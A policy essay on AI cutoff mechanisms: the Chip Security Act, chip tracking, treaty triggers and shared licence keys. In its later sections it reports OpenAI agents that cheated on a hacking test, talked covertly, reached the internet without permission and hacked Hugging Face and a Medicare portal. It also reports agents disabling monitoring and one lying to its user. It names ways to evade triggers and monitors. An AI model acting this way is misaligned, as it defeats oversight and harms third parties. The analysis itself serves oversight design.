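The main American bill on location checks, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China and would not create usage limits. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

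In June Huizenga offered a version of the text as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would oblige the Commerce Secretary to require a reliable way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to China or other prohibited destinations. Companies could use signal-delay checks, regular on-site audits, or written confirmation from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips. The Secretary could also accept other methods that give significant confidence.

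The bill does not require a remote shutdown. Under one clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The bill also cannot be read as requiring hardware changes for location checks. It cannot be read as covering chips inside the United States either, so it would add nothing to what officials know about American data centres.

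The original bill came closer to a cutoff law. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, it would have had the government study ways to check a chip's workload or change how the chip functions, including with a kill switch. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), already contained the clause about kill switches.

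The parts of the June text that would be most useful for an emergency cutoff are optional. The Secretary "may" keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and the final regulations "may" make companies report chips that they cannot account for. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the reporting rule was mandatory in the version the committee passed, and argues that the record should be mandatory too. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for inspections that are "periodic" rather than random, because this could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

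The deadlines are long. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until mid-September 2027 to propose regulations and until 20 December 2027 to put the first requirement into force. The original bill allowed 180 days for that requirement. Stronger methods might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

By 15 July the leaders of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment in a package of agreed changes, according to Senator Jim Banks' office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, relaying Politico). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose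 approval was needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December the bill was not yet law and Congress had not released the final defence text, so the details above could change. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law.

### The dispute over the bill

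Critics worry that tracking features would give attackers a new way into chips, and NVIDIA has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters reply that a signal-delay check needs only a software update, uses channels that chips already have for proving their identity, and cannot slow a chip down or read its work. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS Action Fund, makes this case in detail. The argument is convincing for the delay check, which is much less dangerous than a remote shutdown function would be. It is weaker for the register, since a list of where the world's AI chips are would interest any spy agency.

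The same group overstates the bill's protection when it says kill switches are forbidden. The clause only prevents officials from treating the bill as an instruction to require one. It leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged, and a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily.

On privacy, supporters argue that a location accurate to about 50 miles reveals less than the temperature and power readings operators already collect, and that the data would stay with companies unless something went wrong. Whether it would stay with companies depends on how officials use the bill, because the June text would let the Commerce Department demand the information it needs for its own record of every exported chip.

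The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Since NVIDIA is now building such a system, the claim that it is infeasible looks weak. For data centres that stay offline, the bill allows audits instead.

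The cost also looks manageable. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. At about $36,000 a chip, the servers would cost at most as much each year as 350 of those chips. These figures leave out the inspectors needed to follow up suspicious results, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau is already short of money and staff.

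*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious than the bill's supporters. It finds that location checks, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections.

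Lost sales are harder to predict. Trade groups fear that foreign buyers will avoid American chips that report their location. Supporters answer that without tracking, the government would have to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, so verification should allow more exports. That depends on officials relaxing the export rules once tracking works, and the June text only calls for them to consider recommending this. The text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they become an undue burden on American competitiveness. China's government has denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

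### What NVIDIA offers already

NVIDIA has developed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, starting with its Blackwell generation of chips. The company's fleet-management software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Faisal reports that three days later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

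This could produce a partial register of foreign data centres before the Commerce Department has to write any rules. It would cover customers who deal openly with NVIDIA, but smugglers have good reason to avoid the software. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in not finding too many of its customers at fault. For that reason, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, and that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

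## Could states agree in advance on what triggers a cutoff?

If an AI project becomes dangerous in another country, a government must rely on that country's government to stop it, and the two may argue for weeks about whether there is any danger. Some researchers and AI company leaders want states to agree in advance which event triggers a cutoff and who decides that it has happened. Two older agreements, one on nuclear sanctions and one on oil shortages, contain triggers of this kind, and both have been through real crises.

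### Sanctions that return by default

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a snapback, which restores suspended sanctions after a fixed period unless the Council votes to keep them suspended.

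Any state in the deal could tell the Council that it believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. Sanctions then came back automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. The complaining state did not have to convince anyone, and if it was a permanent member of the Council, it could veto that resolution, using a power that normally blocks sanctions to restore them.

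France, Germany and the UK started the process on 28 August 2025, complaining among other things that Iran held far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait another six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

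Iran, Russia and China denied that the step was valid. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October they wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, did not accept that they had to enforce the UN sanctions. The deadline determined when the UN sanctions became law again, but how much they restricted Iran depended on which states enforced them.

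The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. When it tried in 2020 to start the countdown to restoring UN sanctions, nearly every other Security Council member replied that it no longer had the right to, and the attempt failed. The trigger's wording did not require proof of a violation, so the dispute was instead about who was entitled to complain.

The snapback also did nothing to make anyone complain sooner. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and the Europeans used the snapback six years later, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. Even with a prompt complaint, it would be slow for an AI emergency. In the earlier worked example, where the government learns of the danger on day 5, a complaint on day 6 would restore sanctions on day 36, only four days before the government with no preparation had its shutdown order in force. An AI version would need to take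 effect within a few days of a complaint, and it would have to stop chips that are already running as well as new sales.

### The oil trigger that no shortage set off

After Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, a group of industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their 1974 agreement set a numerical trigger. If the group's oil supply fell by 7 per cent or more, or was about to, every member would cut consumption and draw on its reserves, and members with more oil would pass some to those with less. A single country that lost 7 per cent of its own supply could also ask for help.

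The agency's staff would declare the shortfall, and committees of member governments would then review the figures under a series of 48-hour deadlines, taking eight days at most. The scheme would then go ahead by default, as the snapback does, and members had to put it into effect within another 15 days unless a large majority voted to stop it. On paper, oil would start moving between countries about three weeks after the staff's finding.

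In the agency's first fifty years, governments never put the sharing scheme into effect. They came closest during the Iranian revolution of 1979, when Sweden asked for help under the rule for single countries and did not get it. The group as a whole lost less than 7 per cent of its supply, but buyers panicked and the price of oil more than doubled. Most of the damage came through the price, but the trigger was based on lost supply.

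Governments instead adopted a looser arrangement, deciding case by case whether to release oil from their reserves together. They did release oil together five times between 1991 and 2022. In January 1991, with war against Iraq approaching, they agreed on a plan to put 2.5 million barrels a day on the market. They activated it on 17 January, within a day of the first air strikes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they needed about four days to act.

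These response times are good, partly because the 1974 agreement had made members build up the reserves and meet regularly. But the numerical trigger, which was meant to remove political judgment, played no direct part. When officials had the choice, they preferred to prepare the response in advance and decide for themselves when to use it.

### Triggers in the AI treaty drafts

Most AI proposals have gone back to a numerical trigger, the compute threshold, which limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Regulators can measure this computation before anyone knows what the model can do, and it is hard to hide because training a leading model takes a large number of chips.

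Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call their version a Compute Pause Button in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They reject tests of a model's dangerous abilities as the main trigger because tests cannot catch dangers that nobody thought to test for. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 uses the amount of computing to determine which models auditors examine, and the auditors' findings to determine whether development must pause.

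The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if it comes soon, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra scrutiny, and monitor those above 10²². *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades. According to Barnett and colleagues, it would require licences based on compute thresholds, ban abilities such as self-improvement, and make developers justify their systems' safety.

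| Proposal | Trigger | Who judges | What stops | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | an audit finds unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | a network of national AI safety institutes | development of that model | once the institutes have finished the audit and agreed |
| MIRI draft | training above 10²⁴ operations | a treaty body that tracks chips and checks their use | the training run | no new decision, but inspectors have to find the run |
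| *A Narrow Path* | large-scale training without a licence, or a banned ability | regulators acting under national law and a treaty | the unlicensed or banned work | before the work starts, if the developer applies |
| Compute Pause Button | training above a ceiling | experts revise the ceiling; regulators or the chips apply it | training beyond the ceiling | at once, if the chips enforce it |

A low limit leaves little time to react. In the earlier metering example, 10,000 chips needed 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The same chips would pass MIRI's limit in under three days. Monthly inspections would usually come after the run had finished, so a low limit needs either continuous monitoring or chips that stop by themselves.

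A fixed number also becomes outdated as engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the computing needed fell to a third each year, a ceiling revised annually would be three times too high by the end of the year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose letting regulators change the ceiling quickly, and lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less computing. Rival states would have to accept those changes without negotiating each one, which is a much bigger commitment than agreeing to a single number.

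*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, would have the parties assume that any project exceeding the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Nobody would then have to prove what its developers intended, which could otherwise take months.

Like the 7 per cent rule, a compute trigger relies on a number that may not reflect the danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were finished models under test, so no limit on training would have stopped them once they were running. A trigger for that kind of emergency would have to be based on the models' behaviour, and states have not agreed how to describe that behaviour.

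In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a trigger agreed in advance for companies rather than states. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause certain research and notify its competitors, who would pause similar work until everyone had adequate precautions. That plan includes a rule for restarting, whereas Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments in the study fully specified who coordinates a stop and when operation may resume.

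### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation to coordinate and did not call for a slowdown now. The statement therefore has no trigger, but it might lead governments to build the chip tracking and inspections that a trigger would need.

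Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had meanwhile forced the company to halt model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But such pauses tend to be short because, according to the employees' statement, each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Perez describes the coordinated part as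 capability checkpoints and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal on the day it appeared.

At a checkpoint, a company whose model had reached an agreed level of ability would have to show that its safety work had kept up before going further. Amodei's evaluators, like the government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft, could speed up detection. But they could not order anything to stop, and Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

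Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf is right about penalties, since in June Anthropic resisted the informal demand but obeyed the formal order.

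The responses since then have mostly been voluntary. At the end of September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If a model escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, a hotline could shorten detection by days, but it would not oblige either government to act.

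*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for American legislation. Under these principles, the government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one.

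The waiting period is the most automatic trigger in the proposal, because it starts when a better model exists, without anyone having to find a danger first. An agency would still have to decide which models are "significantly" better. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on itself.

In the median projection of Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These projections have very wide ranges, but they suggest that the wait would mainly give evaluators time to examine each model, which is still worth having.

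Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make highly capable AI safe. If it takes more than a year or two, a country with a lead can't do it alone, and the triggers have to work between rival countries.

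### Who would sign the licences?

States could use expiring chip licences to enforce an agreement without waiting for each government to act. Each chip needs regular approval with a valid digital signature. If one government held the signing key, it could stop everyone else's chips, which no rival would accept. States could instead divide the key among themselves.

With a threshold signature, each of several parties holds a share of the key, and a fixed number of them must take part to produce one valid signature. Nobody ever holds the whole key. The chip only sees an ordinary signature, so its circuits can stay the same. If there are n parties and k must sign, the chips stop when too few are left to make up k:

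refusals needed to stop the chips = n − k + 1

Suppose five states share the key to all the chips and licences last a week. The states become convinced of the same danger at different times, so they start refusing to sign licences on days 6, 10, 20, 40 and 90.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Licences end from | Last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | day 6 | day 13 |
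| 4 of 5 | 2 | day 10 | day 17 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | day 20 | day 27 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | day 40 | day 47 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | day 90 | day 97 |

If all five states must sign, the most cautious one determines the pace for all of them. A state that wants to obstruct the others could also threaten to stop the world's AI chips over a trade dispute. If one state's signature is enough, a government that wants its own project to continue can keep approving it, and the others can't stop it without breaking the agreement.

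Requiring signatures from three of the five states looks like a fair compromise, and it tolerates accidental outages well. If each state's signing system were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, chips would be unable to get new licences about 5 per cent of the time if all five states had to sign, but only about 0.001 per cent of the time if three did. A thief would need three shares of the signing key to approve a forbidden project, and a saboteur would have to destroy three to disable the chips permanently.

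Politically, though, a three-of-five rule favours any three members who side together. If the members were the United States, Japan, the UK, China and Russia, the first three could sign without the other two. If licences named particular chips, they could also refuse to license Chinese chips while renewing the licences for their own. China and Russia could neither keep their own chips running nor stop anyone else's. China would presumably not join such an agreement, and the United States would not join one with the majority reversed.

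The parties could sign a single batch of licences for all members at once, so that no member could be cut off alone. Three states that refused to sign would then stop their own chips too, so they would be unlikely to refuse for a petty reason. But they might also hesitate in a real emergency.

Another possibility is to require one signature from each rival camp. Petrie's security blocks would make this easy, because a manufacturer could build one camp's public key into half of a chip's blocks and the other's into the rest. Either camp could then stop all the chips by withholding its signature. This is the rule that every party must sign, applied to two parties. The side with more AI chips, at present the United States, has more to lose under it.

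Shared signing already helps secure the domain name system, which the whole internet relies on. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the system's master security key at two guarded sites, and its staff can use the key only when at least three of seven trusted outsiders attend. In February 2020 a jammed safe postponed a signing ceremony by a few days, but nothing broke because the existing signatures were still valid. Two months later, with the pandemic preventing travel, ICANN produced nine months of signatures in advance.

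Stockpiling signatures made sense for the internet, where nobody wants them to run out. With chips, a nine-month stockpile would let a dangerous project run for nine months after the parties stopped signing. The ICANN volunteers want the same outcome, whereas the holders of the chip keys would be rivals whose intelligence agencies are good at stealing keys. A treaty would also need inspectors at the factories to confirm that each chip contained the shared key and no others.

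### Would states bind themselves?

The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI. A Treasury official quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If both governments reason this way, neither will pause, even if both would prefer that everyone did.

In 2015 Russia and China agreed to a snapback that they could not veto, but it applied only to Iran. No permanent member accepted a trigger that could be used against itself, as the United States and China would have to do with AI. The oil agreement is a closer precedent because its members did bind themselves. But even though they were allies with a common problem, they refused Sweden's request to activate it.

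A conditional agreement is easier to sign than an immediate pause because it requires little of the parties until the trigger is met. That advantage ends at that point, because the country in the lead has the most to lose by complying. An agreement is therefore more likely to hold if the parties set up enforcement before they know who will be ahead.

People who want an agreement differ on how to reach one. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says it is reasonable to start with domestic rules and expand them later. It argues that domestic limits would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US–China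 dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance.

IFP's suggestion requires the least from either government and seems the most likely to be adopted soon. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report within a day would be a modest start, and it would give the new hotline a specific use. Drawing up the list would also test whether the two governments can agree on definitions before anyone's chip supply depends on them.

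### Would they agree on the facts?

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents verification technology as a substitute for trust, as it was in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic that states could soon verify many kinds of agreement, but only with a great deal of political will and access to each other's data centres. They think most of the technical methods are years from ready. Where the technology is missing, inspectors can often check compliance in person.

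In one method they describe, a data centre declares what its chips have been doing, inspectors check samples, for instance by rerunning some of the work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. How hard this is depends on the limit. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed in the metering example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would use 96 per cent of them, so the operator could rule one out by accounting for 5 per cent of the month's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use less than 10 per cent, so the operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent. MIRI's stricter limit would be safer if everyone obeyed it, but much harder to check.

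Re-running another country's work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, and none exists yet. A state could cheat by splitting a run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to cover fairly small data centres too.

Capability triggers are harder still. Barnett and colleagues consider the technology for defining compute thresholds ready, but think measurable capability thresholds still need significant work. A post on the open problems of a slowdown, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, asks how anyone would know that the condition for stopping had been met. Without OpenAI's records, a foreign government would have needed longer than the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack, and other states might not have believed its accusation.

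The parties could follow the snapback and let a complaint start the clock without proof. For AI, one state's complaint might stop a named project for 72 hours while inspectors went in, and the stop would then lapse unless a majority extended it. This would be fast, and a false accusation would delay a project by three days. But it would cause more false alarms than requiring proof, and a state could harass a competitor with repeated complaints unless the agreement limited how many it could make.

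### Would they stay?

The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after the Council endorsed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that it had served the rest in 1993. Even a notice period that everyone respects gives a dangerous project a lot of time. In three months, the 10,000 chips in the metering example could finish three training runs of 10²⁵ operations, one after another.

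Shared licence keys would make an agreement harder to leave. A government that expels inspectors can keep using its chips, but if it quit a licensing agreement, its chips would stop working within one licence period unless enough of the other parties kept signing. To avoid this, it would have to break the protection on thousands of chips or replace them with chips made outside the system, as China could increasingly do with its own. Either would take time and give the other parties warning.

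The more effective the agreed cutoff is, the more a government gives up by joining. Officials who expected to want to leave would insist on long licences, a stockpile of signed files or a reserve of unlicensed chips, and each of these would weaken the agreement for everyone from the start.

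## What evidence should trigger a cutoff, and how often would it be wrong?

Even if governments could verify each other's data centres perfectly, the trigger they agreed on could still be a poor one. It could cut off supply when there is no real emergency (a false alarm) or fail to do so when there is one (a missed alarm). Making a trigger more sensitive to avoid missed alarms usually produces more false alarms.

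### Four kinds of evidence

Proposed triggers rely on how much computing a project has used, how capable its model is in tests, whether the model has already misbehaved, or whether the developer has missed a report or refused an inspection.

| Evidence | Earliest it could trigger a cutoff | Typical false alarm | Typical missed alarm | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | before or during training | a large but harmless model | a finished model that misbehaves | split the run across several sites |
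| Measured capability | during or after training, before release | a model no more dangerous than those already on sale | an ability that the testers failed to bring out | train the model for the test |
| Observed incident | once something has gone wrong | a minor fault that looks like an escape | harm that nobody notices or traces | classify the incident as research |
| Missed report or inspection | the day after the deadline | a late form | a punctual report that leaves out the danger | file on time and lie |

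A computing limit can trigger a cutoff earliest, but it is also the crudest trigger. If 50 training runs a year passed the limit and one produced a dangerous model, a cutoff at the limit would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The limit works better for choosing which projects to examine, which is how the conditional treaty described earlier uses it.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, treats test results as useful markers for when to intervene. But it warns that research benchmarks miss much of the real world's complexity, and that tests must be kept secure so that developers can't game them. Tests of an AI system's values can also give very different results after simple changes to the experiment.

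A test result also means little unless it is compared with results from models already available. Anthropic used such a comparison in its defence of Fable 5 in June. A capability trigger would have to specify how much more dangerous than those models a new one must be.

Incidents are the most convincing evidence and usually the latest. Small ones can come weeks before a serious one, though, if somebody recognises them.

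Noticing a missed report or inspection requires no understanding of AI, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the project is. In February 1993 North Korea refused to let international inspectors visit two suspected nuclear waste sites. The refusal was a good warning, since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors and its incomplete records helped persuade the American and British governments in 2002 and 2003 that it was hiding banned weapons. After the invasion, investigators found none of the stockpiles those governments had described.

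### Which triggers would have worked in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face in July began about two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

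On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' improvised message board. The people on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the software store. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, so they had the store repaired and resumed testing.

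By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after another alert, and linked them to the attack the next day.

The usual figure of four days for tracing the attack starts from Hugging Face's public disclosure. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the break-in until OpenAI told Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

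A computing limit would not have helped, because a limit that caught the model mainly responsible would also have caught GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size and which OpenAI released to the public in July.

A capability trigger would also have been unreliable. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped, but most of them had already found the answers by cheating. OpenAI's scoring did not check how they got the answers, so the score would have been misleading. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

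An incident trigger that stopped a test after unauthorised internet access could have worked in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents had also been exchanging notes on an outside wiki since 24 May, and a moderator there noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Part of the problem was that it had historically treated such behaviour largely as a research question and reported it in research publications, as it told SiliconANGLE.

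A strict rule would also have caught Anthropic and Meta, which both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A government might count these incidents as useful early warnings or as false alarms, depending on what it considers an emergency. It should decide that before the rule is triggered.

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal took much longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

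| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | an OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
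| 19 September | the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been told | 92 |

The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The public learned of the breach on about 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

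If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovering the breach, the email would have been due by 13 August, four weeks earlier. But Australian officials didn't know there was anything to report, so they couldn't have noticed a missing report. A trigger based on missed reports works only when somebody expects a report on a particular date. No reporting rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's own team found the breach, and the agent had finished its task long before then.

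The October cases caused the least damage, yet they fit the proposed legal definitions best. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents doing routine programming. On 3 October one switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it interpreted an earlier instruction not to send messages as covering them. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that the other had removed a monitoring connection while moving a program and then falsely told the user it hadn't.

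OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It did not count the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The cases happened during real work, so the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would not obviously apply. The act also lists hiding an action from a monitoring system as an incident, so, read literally, it might let the government shut down a leading model over a badly understood instruction. The drafters probably wrote that list before hearing of the attack on Hugging Face, because their draft is dated 13 July and the company disclosed the attack three days later, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes.

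| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | no use, since other leading models would trip it too | the same | the same |
| Measured capability | doubtful, since the agents cheated on the test | possible, if testers had rated the model's hacking ability | no, the work was ordinary programming |
| Incident, seen by OpenAI | late May | by 12 August | 3 to 6 October |
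| Incident, known to outsiders | 16 July, source known on 21 July | 10 September | 20 October |
| Missed report | no | 13 August under a 24-hour rule, but invisible to officials | at once, if the monitor had to check in regularly |

The last cell suggests a simple improvement, which is to require monitoring systems to send a signal every few minutes. Switching one off would then produce a missed report straight away, much as an expired licence stops a chip. This requirement would not catch an agent that kept the signal going and suppressed only the alerts.

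### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

Three cases from one company are a small sample. Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, which had 1,480 entries in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme, and two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Removing the cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

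In 972 of the cases, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. A product that its maker withdrew after the harm was over did not count as stopped. Private decisions, such as withdrawing a product, accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agency orders for 58, court orders for 41, cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers for 34 and built-in technical cutoffs for 32.

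Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a way to stop it was possible in principle but did not exist, usually because legal authority was missing (506 cases) rather than technology (126). For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing more often (30 cases) than legal authority (five).

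The 80 per cent figure is easy to misuse. Most of the incidents involve problems such as deepfakes, misinformation and biased software, for which nobody would propose cutting off a company's chips. The database also depends on public reports, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented any harm, which probably makes stops look rarer than they are. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and about 32 per cent of those ended in a stop, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic tools. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, the kind of system that caused trouble in 2026.

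The classification was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed and changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on the choice to count harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. The finding that most harms run their course seems sound, because Perez decided most close calls against it. Deciding them the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent.

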